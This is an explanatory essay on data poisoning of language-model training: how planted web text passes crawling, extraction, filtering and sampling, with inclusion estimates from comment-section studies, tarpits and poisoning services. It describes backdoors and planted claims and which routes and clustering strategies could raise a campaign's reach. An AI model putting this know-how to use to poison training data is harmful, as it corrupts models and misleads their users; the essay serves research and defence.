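# What a data-poisoning campaign must survive to affect a training run

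## How does a web page become part of a language model's training?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads text in units called tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a question or the opening of a sentence, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model to do this on trillions of tokens instead of writing the rules by hand. Most of the training text comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

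Data poisoning takes advantage of this. Someone places or alters documents, hoping that a future model will learn something from them that its developer does not want. Most attempts aim at either a backdoor or a planted claim.

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the prompt. For example, a model might answer cookery questions normally but reply in rhyme whenever a question mentions a particular made-up village, whose name is the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only normal answers, so ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

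A planted claim is a false or slanted statement that a campaign wants the model to repeat to anyone who asks, so it needs no trigger. For example, a campaign might plant the claim that an invented brand of paint keeps bees calmer than any other, so that the model recommends it to every beginner with a new hive. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead sort attackers by their target. Some want to reach the model's users through the model, and others want to damage the model itself, for instance by making it answer certain phrases with nonsense. Attackers who target users would mostly plant claims, and those who want to damage the model would more often use a backdoor, but either group could use either method.

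### From publication to the candidate pool

Take an ordinary page with no ill intent behind it. A beekeeping club publishes six hundred words on getting hives through the winter.

A published page can affect a model only after a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, requests the page and stores its content, which is called a capture. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, and many developers also rely on Common Crawl, a foundation that releases a free archive of the web about once a month. Each archive is a snapshot, meaning the set of pages that a crawler stored in one dated crawl, and each 2026 snapshot holds between 1.97 and 2.3 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawler gathered that month's pages between 7 and 20 August from 40.2 million hosts, and it had never visited about 0.7 billion of the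 addresses before. If the club had published its page on 21 August, the page would have missed this snapshot, and a later one might or might not have included it. The stored copy doesn't change, so if the club corrects a mistake in September, the August copy still contains the mistake.

The next steps depend on the developer, and few developers describe them fully. The best-documented recent case is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with the training data and code. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots that ran to 31 December 2024, then applied a curation pipeline, a fixed series of steps that turns raw crawled pages into training text.

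The pipeline begins with text extraction, in which a program strips out the page's code and keeps the readable words. The bee page comes out as a title and some paragraphs, perhaps with some leftover menu text. Olmo 3's filters then drop pages from spam and adult sites on a blocklist, followed by documents that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves, or use stock spam phrases. A small classifier predicts each document's language, and the pipeline keeps only those labelled English. If the club also published the page in Welsh, this step removes that version.

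Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical documents, shrinks the collection almost as much. A page that sat unchanged through thirty crawls enters the pipeline thirty times. The Olmo 3 pipeline first removes exact copies, then groups near-copies and keeps the most recently crawled one from each group. Finally, it cuts long passages that recur across documents, such as the same footer on every page of a site. These steps reduce the thirty copies of the bee page to one, and a page that somebody has copied whole onto a thousand websites to roughly one.

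| Stage in Olmo 3 | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After the filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Candidate pool, after removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Training mix | at most 3.15 billion |

All documents left after curation form the candidate pool, from which a training run draws its data. Web pages make up 97 per cent of the documents in Olmo 3's pool, which also contains academic PDFs, program code and encyclopedia articles.

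The 3.15 billion in the last row of the table is safer to read as an upper limit on the number of unique documents. Ettinger and colleagues describe it as an actual count of unique documents, but they also list more code documents and more mathematics pages in the mix than the pool contains, which is possible only if they counted repeats. Even so, at least two thirds of the web documents in the pool never entered the mix.

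The developers weighted this mix by topic and quality instead of sampling documents evenly. A classifier had given each web document a quality score, and the developers had sorted the pool by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. They took more from topics such as science and software, left out the lowest grades, and repeated the best-scoring documents up to seven times. A tidy page on beekeeping might appear several times or not at all, depending on how the classifier scored it.

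Dividing the bottom figure in the table by the top one gives about 1.2 per cent, but this is not a web page's chance of reaching the model. The 252.6 billion are captures, many of them of the same page, so a page can lose twenty-nine copies and still get in. The table also leaves out pages that no crawler stored. Planted text has a different chance of getting in, which Graf and colleagues estimate at 0.13 per cent for text in comment sections.

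### What training does with the page

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Its pretraining used about 5.5 trillion tokens and took about six weeks on up to 1,024 specialised processors.

The work consists of a great many small steps. In each one the training program takes a batch of text sequences, and for every position in every sequence the model computes how probable it finds the token that really comes next. The program averages the errors into a single number, the loss:

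L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and N for the number of tokens in the batch. The loss is high when the model gave the real text a low probability. The program then works out in which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves all of them a very short way. In its simplest form the rule is

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

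where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Then comes the next batch. No step files the document away as a document. What remains of the bee page afterwards is a slight shift in billions of numbers that every other page has shifted too.

An exposure is one occasion in a run when the model trains on a poisoned document or on the pattern it carries. A single exposure has very little weight. A web document of average length in Olmo 3's pool has about 840 tokens, so if it is drawn once, it makes up about one part in seven billion of the training mix. Within its training step, it is all or part of one sequence among thousands, and only its share of the averaged gradient pushes the model towards bees.

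A small share of the training data still leaves a measurable trace, at least for a while. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training partly trained versions of an earlier OLMo model on the usual data, with batches of 2,048 sequences in the main setting. To some batches they added short passages about people and places that GPT-4 had invented, so that the facts could not have appeared in the model's earlier training. After every step they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of test sentences about those facts.

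When the model trained on a passage once, the probability of the right ending rose distinctly within a few steps, then fell as training continued on other text. When it trained on the passage ten times, a hundred steps apart, each exposure added to what remained of the earlier gains. Exact repeats produced larger gains than reworded versions, but those gains faded faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the experiment. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. A model late in its training learned facts no faster than one in the middle.

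A model learns a fact gradually over repeated exposures and forgets some of it in between, so a fact from a page that appears only once is usually lost. The models in these experiments were fairly small by present standards, and the invented facts were easier to learn because nothing else in the corpus contradicted them. A planted claim about a well-known subject would presumably be harder to learn, because many other pages give the ordinary account. Some patterns, however, take hold after surprisingly few exposures. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents.

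After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material. Over a fifth of this was web text that scored high for quality, so a well-scored page had a second chance to be included. A brief stage on long documents followed. Then came post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developers trained it on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Much of this material is synthetic, meaning other models generated it, and the club's page has no obvious way into it. Post-training still matters to a poisoning campaign because it changes how the model answers and can weaken what it learned in pretraining. The developer then publishes the parameters or puts them into a product, and a page that has left no trace in them by then can affect only a later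 model.

### Training and retrieval

Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. The software sends a query to a search index, fetches a few pages and adds their text to the prompt alongside the user's question. The model then generates its reply from that prompt. This process, called retrieval, does not change the model's parameters.

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim from a planted page on the day the page goes online, without any model having trained on it. Reports of a chatbot repeating a new falsehood are therefore weak evidence of poisoned training until we know whether the chatbot was searching. Once the page disappears from the web and the search index, a search can no longer find it, but a claim learned in training stays in the model's parameters for as long as people use that model.

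Website owners can treat training and search separately, up to a point. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training material and another, OAI-SearchBot, for its search results. A site can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. If it allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the owner cannot tell from a logged visit alone how the page was used.

### Why the question concerns one particular run

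A training run is one complete training of one model, on a fixed selection of data in a fixed order. Each run has its own cut-off date, sources, filters and sample, so whether a text is "in the training data" depends on the run.

A model's training data seldom has a single cut-off date. Olmo 3's general web pages run to the end of December 2024 and its mathematics pages to September 2024, while its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. A false sentence added to Wikipedia in the summer of 2023 could not have reached Olmo 3 through that copy, but it could have through another website that quoted the article, if a crawler had stored that page in time.

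Pipelines also change between models from the same developer. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the institute's first model of that name, describes a corpus of about 3.7 billion web documents. Its pipeline filtered pages by language, then by quality and content, and then removed duplicates. Olmo 3 applies most of its rules before the language check and uses its quality classifier after deduplication, to influence which pages are sampled. A page near the threshold of one of these filters could easily pass in one pipeline and fail in the other.

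Whether a page reaches a model also depends on which documents are sampled from the pool. From the same pool that fed Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also prepared a small mix for cheaper experiments, with 84.5 million web documents, less than one per cent of the pool's web documents. Even if two models shared every snapshot and filter, the bee page could be in only one model's data. The amount of pretraining data also differs a little within the Olmo 3 family. The 32-billion-parameter model stopped pretraining at about 5.5 trillion tokens, while the longest run in the family went on to 5.9 trillion.

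An outsider can look all this up for Olmo 3 because its data mixes are public. Most developers publish nothing comparable. *OLMo* notes that even developers who release a model's parameters often withhold the pretraining data. For closed commercial models, outsiders must largely infer the sources, filters and sampling.

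## What is the chance that a planted text ends up in a training set?

Although outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data, anyone can put test text through a public pipeline and count how much comes out at the other end. Graf and colleagues did this for comments on web pages, with a method they call HALFLIFE. They estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted text ends up in the finished training set, as a product of three factors:

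P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the share of pages on which a stranger can place text. P(captured) is the share of those pages where the text is still present after capture and text extraction. P(not filtered) is the share of extracted texts that get through the rest of the curation pipeline.

Multiplying the factors is valid because each counts only pages that passed the previous step. Multiplying percentages for the web as a whole would be valid only if the steps were independent, which is unlikely. For example, an abandoned blog may be both easy to post on and full of the junk that filters remove. Graf and colleagues measured filtering on pages that have comments, so their figure already reflects any such connection.

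### Following a comment through the pipeline

Comment sections let strangers add text to sites they do not own, and many unrelated sites have them. Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot, about one in 12,000 of its 2.16 billion pages (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*). They used a program to detect the code that common comment systems leave in a page, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of the sample.

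The researchers did the rest of the work offline, because posting poisoned comments on real sites could have harmed the people who run and use them. In the stored copies, they replaced existing comments with test texts, question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the text extractor that Olmo 3's developers used. Extractors sometimes discard comments as clutter, but this one kept 71.9 per cent of the test comments. Finally, the researchers applied the simple rules, the language check and the quality classifier from Olmo 3's pipeline. The table shows what happens to a million crawled pages at each of these steps.

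| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the language check | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filter rates multiply to 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055, and the whole estimate is then

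0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent without explaining the difference, which is too small to matter beside the other uncertainties.

The 0.13 per cent is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. Among pages with comments, the share is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent. The relevant figure depends on how a campaign chooses its pages. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To get that many into the training set, a campaign would need about 190,000 attempts if it tried pages at random, or about 6,300 if it tried only pages with comments. Both numbers hold only if every comment gets published, which is far from realistic.

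Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13 per cent with Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, and conclude that planted comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies. Their figure is a share of crawled pages, whereas Wikipedia's is a share of a finished dataset. The pipeline discards most crawled pages, so the poisoned ones would make up more than 0.13 per cent of what remains, and using the finished dataset for both figures would strengthen the conclusion. But the comparison also assumes that somebody has planted text on every page with comments, about 73 million pages in this snapshot.

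The content of the planted text seems to make little difference to whether it survives. The filters passed 7.2 per cent of the pages with their original comments and 5.5 per cent with the planted ones, a difference the researchers do not regard as significant. The filters evaluate whole documents, and a few dozen words are a small part of most pages, so whether a page passes probably depends on the text around the comment. A "poisoned document" in this estimate therefore consists mostly of text the attacker did not write.

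### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that programmatic advertisements do not work as a way to get planted text into a training set. Automated auctions place these advertisements on pages while they load, so anyone who can pay can appear on thousands of sites at once without asking each owner.

In a page's code, such an advertisement is only an empty slot and a small program. When a reader opens the page, the browser runs the program, an auction takes place and the winning advertisement fills the slot. Common Crawl stores the code without running the program, so it saves only the empty slot. The researchers examined 1,056,481 advertising units on 330,567 pages from the December snapshot. Of these units, 92.9 per cent were empty slots and 0.15 per cent were image banners. They could not classify the remaining 6.9 per cent, but they found no text advertisements.

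Some crawlers do run a page's programs, as a browser would, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with such a crawler. Most slots now filled, but three quarters of the units loaded inside a frame, a separate page embedded in the first, and the browser keeps the frame's contents out of the surrounding page's text. Only 5.6 per cent of the units put text directly into the page, and none of that text came from an advertiser. About two thirds of it was topic suggestions that Google generates when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray program code.

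P(captured) is therefore close to zero for programmatic advertisements, and so is the whole product. Even if a campaign bought space on every site that sells it and wrote text that any filter would accept, it could still get nothing into the training set. The researchers excluded sponsored articles and other advertising that site owners place in their pages themselves, so the result does not apply to those.

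### From documents to exposures

The HALFLIFE estimate leaves out what happens before and after the steps it covers. The sampled pages were already in Common Crawl, so the estimate does not include the chance that a crawler visits a page after someone has planted text on it. It also ends at the training set, although a run may draw a surviving document once, several times or never. A longer formula can include these steps. It goes beyond anything that Graf and colleagues propose:

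expected exposures = pages planted × captured × extracted × kept by filters × drawn by the run × passes

"Pages planted" counts only pages on which the text has appeared, so it excludes failed attempts. "Captured" here means the chance that a crawler stores the page while the text is on it, whereas HALFLIFE's P(captured) mostly measures extraction. "Drawn by the run" is the share of surviving documents that the run selects, and "passes" is the average number of times it trains on each selected document. Capture needs its own factor because, as *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out, no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

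Here is an invented example. A campaign gets its text onto 10,000 pages. A crawler stores a tenth of them in time, extraction preserves the text on 70 per cent of those, the filters keep 5 per cent of what is left, and the run draws half of the survivors and trains on each once:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 17.5

The number of pages falls from 10,000 to 1,000, then 700, then 35, and the model trains on the planted text between 17 and 18 times. The values for extraction and filtering are close to the HALFLIFE measurements, and the others are made up.

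Errors multiply in a product like this, so if four of the factors could each be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be sixteen times too high or too low. It is also easy to count the loss from quality filtering twice. Graf and colleagues treat quality as a cut-off that a page passes or fails, whereas in Olmo 3 it mainly affects which documents the run draws. Anyone who uses 0.055 for the filters should therefore work out the chance of being drawn only for documents above that cut-off. Without the quality step, the filter figure would be about 0.12.

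Some developers have a language model reword web pages before training, which adds another factor to the calculation. Graf and colleagues tried this on 300 documents containing planted claims that one company or product was better than a rival. The claim remained in 65.3 per cent of the reworded versions. If a pipeline reworded every page, the 17.5 exposures in the example would fall to about 11.

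### Why the average can mislead

The 17.5 is an average over many hypothetical campaigns. A single campaign could end up far from it, especially if its pages tend to survive or disappear together.

If the pages are independent, each yields an exposure with probability 0.00175, and the total number of exposures follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of about 4.2. The total would be between 9 and 26 in about 95% of campaigns.

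Now suppose all 10,000 pages are on one website, and the filters keep or drop the site as a whole. There is a 5 per cent chance that they keep it, which gives the run about 350 exposures. Otherwise the run has none. The average is still 0.05 × 350 = 17.5. The table adds a case in between, with 500 pages on each of 20 sites.

| What the filters keep or drop as a unit | Average exposures | Chance of no exposure | Chance of 250 or more |
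|---|---|---|---|
| Each page | 17.5 | about 1 in 40 million | practically zero |
| Each of 20 sites | 17.5 | 36% | practically zero |
| The one site with all the pages | 17.5 | 95% | 5% |

The campaign that puts all its texts on one site will most likely achieve nothing, but it is the only one of the three with a real chance of reaching 250 exposures. An average number of exposures well below a dangerous level is therefore only weakly reassuring unless we also know how strongly the losses are correlated.

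Real pipelines often drop pages in groups, through a single blocklist entry or deduplication. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven the results can be. The researchers studied tools that people set up against AI crawlers, including tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. They identified eight public addresses that, according to Reddit posts, served such material, and searched for that material in Common Crawl's snapshots from January to June 2026.

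Five of the eight addresses had contributed nothing. One of them blocked AI crawlers, and another returned only notices that the crawler had sent too many requests. Among the other three, one tarpit had 511 captures containing 495 distinct documents. Another reused a small set of pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Filters can also remove similar texts together. Much of the text that Zhang and colleagues collected from Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service, resembles technical documentation, and a single filter rule accounted for most of the removals.

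Deduplication is less likely to remove comments posted on unrelated sites. In the HALFLIFE test, it did not affect their survival, presumably because each comment was part of a different page. But that test compared only whole documents. Olmo 3's pipeline cuts repeated passages, so a long comment repeated on thousands of pages might be less likely to survive there.

### How far to trust the 0.13 per cent

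The 3.4 per cent is probably the weakest factor, because a page that has comments may not let a stranger add one. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues report a larger count of 372,883 comment pages, of which only 84,429 (23 per cent) accept comments from people without an account. If the same proportion applied to the 3.4 per cent, the inclusion probability would drop from 0.13 to 0.03 per cent.

The two counts are hard to reconcile. The larger one comes from 100 of the snapshot's 100,000 files, which should hold about 2.16 million pages. Comment pages would then make up 17 per cent of those pages, and comment pages open to anyone 3.9 per cent. That is close to the main estimate of 3.4 per cent, which may therefore already be limited to something like the open pages, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

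A comment submitted through an open form may not be published. Of the comment pages in the larger count, 85 per cent use the publishing software WordPress, which by default holds a comment for the site owner's approval unless its author already has an approved one. WordPress' *Settings Discussion Screen* also lets owners require a login or close comments on older articles. Many sites also use an automatic spam filter. Akismet, a company that sells one, claims to have blocked about 574 billion pieces of spam, but we cannot tell from that total what share of planted comments gets through.

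Graf and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may make their 3.4 per cent too high. They posted comments on their own WordPress installation and found the text again after extraction, but did not measure how often real site owners let such comments through. If one in ten comments appeared, the estimate would fall to 0.013 per cent.

The factors for extraction and filtering come from a single pipeline, and other pipelines differ widely. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through their own reconstructions of three public pipelines. C4's rules kept 15.3 per cent of the pages, FineWeb's 8.7 per cent and DCLM-baseline's 0.2 per cent. The closest comparable HALFLIFE figure is 4 per cent, for pages with comments. The DCLM-baseline rate is imprecise because it is based on only about four surviving pages, but the gap between the pipelines is too wide to be due to chance.

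Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that pipelines that differ only in their text extractor can keep substantially different pages. Combining the pages that survived under different extractors increased the token yield of DCLM-baseline by up to 71 per cent. The 0.719 and the 0.055 therefore describe Olmo 3's pipeline, and anyone assessing another model would have to measure both again.

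Nobody outside the company can check whether a planted text entered a closed model's training set. Zhang and colleagues note that companies don't publish what their commercial crawlers fetch or store. Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl to represent AI laboratories' crawlers, which may visit other sites, return more or less often and filter differently, so the true figure for a given laboratory could be higher or lower. If a developer removes comments before extraction, which Graf and colleagues recommend as a defence, planted comments are as unlikely to reach the training set as programmatic advertisements.

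Zhang and colleagues made one small check against real data. A tarpit called Nepenthes generates pages by stringing together words that often follow one another, and Common Crawl stored some of its output in 2025. When they ran stored Nepenthes pages from one site through their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0 per cent survived. They then searched the released FineWeb dataset for pages from two 2025 snapshots and found one Nepenthes page from that site. The snapshot it came from held 34 such pages, so a 3.0 per cent survival rate would leave about one.

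The agreement is encouraging, but a single page is weak evidence. If the survival rate were 3 per cent, a search like this would find nothing about a third of the time, and finding one page would not be very surprising if the true rate were 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

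## Will a crawler fetch and store the page in time?

The 0.13 per cent estimate applies only if a crawler has the page's address, selects the page to fetch and receives the planted text while it is still online. Common Crawl is the natural case to study because it publishes its method and results, and because open training data depends heavily on it. Graf and colleagues note that it supplied every document in FineWeb and DCLM, two of the best-known open datasets.

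### How Common Crawl chooses pages

No crawler can fetch the whole web, because the web has no fixed size. Many servers generate pages on request, so an online calendar with a "next month" link can produce new pages for ever. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, a thread on Common Crawl's public forum, Behrendt (2022) asked for a rough figure. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that there is no "entire" web from which to calculate a percentage.

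Common Crawl therefore samples each month from a very long list of known addresses. Nagel (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, gives three sources of new addresses: the previous monthly crawl, a small side crawl just before the main one, and sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. New addresses join the list partly by chance and partly by ranking, and an address drops off if the crawler has not found it for 13 months.

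Each site can have only a limited number of addresses on the list. The limit depends on the site's harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from other sites:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u)

Here d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between site v and site u, and the sum runs over all other sites. A site that is one link away from 10 sites and two links away from another 200 scores 10 + 100 = 110.

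Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* recommends harmonic centrality over PageRank, which scores a site by the importance of the sites that link to it, because harmonic centrality is harder to inflate with artificial links. A thousand spam sites that link only to one another can score at most 999 each, while an ordinary site four links away from 100 million others scores 25 million.

Common Crawl's crawler treats each registered domain as a separate group and takes a number of pages from it that depends on the domain's rank, as Nagel, an engineer there, confirmed in *URL seeds?* (2024). In August 2026, Common Crawl stored 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, an average of only 65 pages per domain. High-ranking domains get far more, so a typical domain probably gets fewer. Even a very prominent site gets only partial coverage. In the thread that Behrendt started, Nagel recalled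 crawling a few hundred thousand YouTube pages, which he called a ridiculously small fraction of the site.

The crawler also estimates how often each page changes. According to Common Crawl (2026), it returns less and less often to pages that change slowly or never, which leaves more room for new and frequently updated ones. If someone adds a comment to an article that has not changed for years, the crawler may not fetch the new version for a long time.

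### How much one snapshot covers

Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages, 17 per cent fewer than the 2.61 billion in its *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). Only a minority of the pages in a snapshot are new to the archive. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 479 million addresses that the crawler had never visited, or 23 per cent of that month's pages. In August the share was about a third.

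Common Crawl measures the overlap between two snapshots by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across both. If two snapshots of 2 billion pages each had 1 billion in common, the overlap would be one third. The overlap in page content, based on data up to late 2024, is so small that it is close to the estimates' 1 per cent error.

Different snapshots may still cover the same pages. The comparison uses a digital fingerprint of the stored content, so two captures of the same article count as different content if even a date in the page's code has changed. Olmo 3's pipeline compared the extracted text instead, and exact copies made up two thirds of the documents that had passed the filters.

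A harder problem is to estimate how many pages the crawler could have fetched but didn't. Paris and Paris (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, do this with the crawler's own records. They picture an urn that contains every address within the crawler's reach. Each crawl draws a share c of the urn at random. Before the next crawl, a share α of the addresses survives and new ones replace the rest. The share of one crawl's addresses that turn up again Δt crawls later is then

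g(Δt) = c · α^Δt

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Its slope gives α and its starting height gives c, so both can be found without knowing the size of the urn. With 15 half-yearly crawls of German academic websites, the method gave a coverage of about 46 per cent.

Paris et al. applied a similar model to Common Crawl's snapshots from 2020 to 2025, counting domains instead of pages. A single urn did not fit the data, because the overlaps between pairs of crawls implied different values from the growth in the total number of domains seen. The two sets of values agreed better when Paris et al. assumed that about 40 per cent of domains form a permanent core that every crawl reaches, while the others come and go. They estimated coverage per crawl at about 78 per cent.

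The 78 per cent says little about any one page, since a domain counts as covered even if the crawler takes a single page from it. For individual pages, the German crawls are more informative. In the newer paper's fit, a page outside the core has a 51 per cent chance of capture in each crawl and a 62 per cent chance of surviving until the next. The chance that some crawl stores the page before it disappears follows from the same model:

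P(ever stored) = c / (1 − α(1 − c)) = 0.51 / (1 − 0.62 × 0.49) ≈ 0.73

Repeated crawls raise the chance of capture from 51 to 73 per cent, but about a quarter of these pages still disappear before any crawl stores them. The figures come from a narrow crawl of one country's universities and do not apply to Common Crawl. The model also gives a missed page the same chance of capture in the next crawl. When a crawler selects pages by rank, a page it has missed once is probably more likely than average to be missed again.

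Neither estimate is fully independent, because Common Crawl employs everyone who wrote the second paper and one of the two people who wrote the first. Outside researchers have examined what the archive leaves out, and Paris et al. cite one such study, Baack's 2024 work on its operational filters. In the 2022 thread, Nagel and Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, both wished for an independent check on whether the ranking picks good pages.

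### How a crawler misses a page

The simplest way for a crawler to miss a page is for the page's address never to get onto its list. The crawler ordinarily can't find a page unless another crawled page links to it or a sitemap lists it. In 2022, sitemaps supplied addresses from only about 12 million domains, while the crawler was visiting more than 30 million.

A site can also turn the crawler away, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of the site. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler obeys the file. Common Crawl records a page as "denied" if robots.txt blocks it or the server refuses the request, and as "failed" if the page is missing or the host is unreachable. Some publishers use legal requests instead, and in 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a list of them.

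Restrictions have spread quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28 per cent of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, an older web dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. They also report that by July 2025 more than one million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other sites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. Unlike robots.txt, these blocks do not rely on the crawler's cooperation. Because a customer may run one page or a hundred thousand, we cannot infer from this figure what share of the web is blocked.

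Blocking a crawler keeps comments planted on a site out of the snapshot, but it also keeps out the site's own articles. If carefully maintained sites block crawlers while neglected ones don't, the remaining pages may be easier on average for a poisoning campaign to tamper with. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

A crawler may also reach a page but fail to get its text. Some servers return an error when a visitor sends too many requests in a given time. Other sites send an almost empty page for the reader's browser to fill in, which is why programmatic advertisements do not end up in Common Crawl. User comments are less affected, since Graf and colleagues found that they are usually in the page's original code. Common Crawl also cuts off very long pages. In March 2025, it raised the limit from 1 MiB, about a million characters of plain English text, to 5 MiB. Few ordinary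 pages come near that, but a comment at the bottom of a very long discussion could be cut off.

### Eight addresses and what the archive stored

Several of these obstacles affected the eight addresses that Zhang and colleagues looked for in Common Crawl's six snapshots from the first half of 2026. They started with 173 candidates and kept only those that Reddit users had disclosed as public sources of poisoned or junk text. They counted a capture only after checking that it contained the generated text, because an archive can hold a site's home page and nothing else.

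| Address | What Common Crawl stored |
|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 captures, 495 distinct documents |
| Self-built tarpit on a blogger's website | 179 captures, 55 distinct documents |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 captures, 14 distinct documents |
| Site that blocks AI crawlers | No generated text |
| Site that fills in its text in the browser | The page without its text |
| Site that limits requests | Only notices that the limit had been reached |
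| Site that served ordinary blog pages | No generated text |
| Independent copy of Poison Fountain | No record at all |

The three successful addresses produced 704 captures and 564 distinct documents. The six snapshots together hold about 12.8 billion pages, so these captures make up roughly one page in 18 million.

Eight sites are too few to establish a general success rate. Even if they had been chosen at random, three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 9 and 76 per cent. They were not a random sample, because people had discussed all eight in public and the tools' developers run the three that worked. Such sites probably attract more links than a volunteer's copy, and the one independent copy of Poison Fountain left no record.

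The total may also be far too low. The developer of another tarpit, Iocaine, runs two sites that no Reddit post in the study mentioned. The researchers found 4,353 distinct documents of generated text from these sites, nearly eight times as many as from all the disclosed addresses, but left them out of the 564 because the sites did not meet their selection rule. Other undisclosed sites may also have contributed and would be hard to find. Poison Fountain, for example, generates new text for every request, so a researcher cannot search the archive for a known passage.

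Common Crawl's budgets seem to limit how much any one site can contribute. Zhang and colleagues sent their own crawler into a local copy of the Iocaine maze and stopped it after 1,500 requests, when it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. An ordinary site of similar design ran out of addresses after 395 requests. A crawler without limits could stay in such a maze indefinitely, but Common Crawl took an average of 85 pages per snapshot from the Nepenthes maze. The limit per site is a likely reason, although Nepenthes also deliberately sends its pages slowly.

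### What AI companies' own crawlers collect

Outsiders know much less about AI companies' own crawlers, including how they rank sites and how many pages they take from each. These crawlers may run scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not, and if so, they could store text missing from the public archive.

An AI company's crawler and Common Crawl's may also receive different pages from the same site. The tools that Zhang and colleagues studied typically sit in front of a normal website and send junk only to visitors that match a list of crawlers. A site could therefore give GPTBot nonsense and Common Crawl the real article, or the reverse. The public archive would then be a poor guide to what the company had collected.

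Blocking a company's crawler may not keep a page out of its models. Paris et al. write that Common Crawl underlies the web portions of GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM, so a developer could get the page from that archive even if its own crawler could not fetch it. Those model families go back several years, and it is not public how much their newest models still rely on the archive.

### When the text has to be online

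Every training run has a last web snapshot, and a page that appears after it cannot affect that run. Olmo 3's web pages end in December 2024, and the version of FineWeb that Zhang and colleagues searched ends in June 2025, so none of the 704 captures from 2026 could have reached a model through either dataset. Of the three successful addresses, only the Nepenthes maze was archived early enough for that version of FineWeb, with 53 pages from four crawls in 2025.

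The cut-off depends on when the data was crawled, not on when the model is released. A model trained in 2027 on the same version of FineWeb would still learn from pages crawled in June 2025 or earlier, including some that their owners have since corrected or deleted. A campaign that starts in 2026 would be too late to affect that model, but one that ended in 2024 might still affect it.

A text can also fall between two snapshots. Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl ended on 18 June and the next began on 7 July, so anything that was online only between those dates missed both. More generally, suppose a text stays up for D days and the crawler stores the page once every R days, at a moment unrelated to the text. As long as D is shorter than R, the chance of capture is about

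P(captured in time) ≈ D/R

If a moderator deletes a comment after three days and the crawler returns every ninety days, the chance that the crawler fetches the comment is 1 in 30. If the moderator deletes it after an hour, the chance is 1 in 2,160. Prompt moderation can therefore greatly reduce poisoning, even if the moderator only wants to remove spam.

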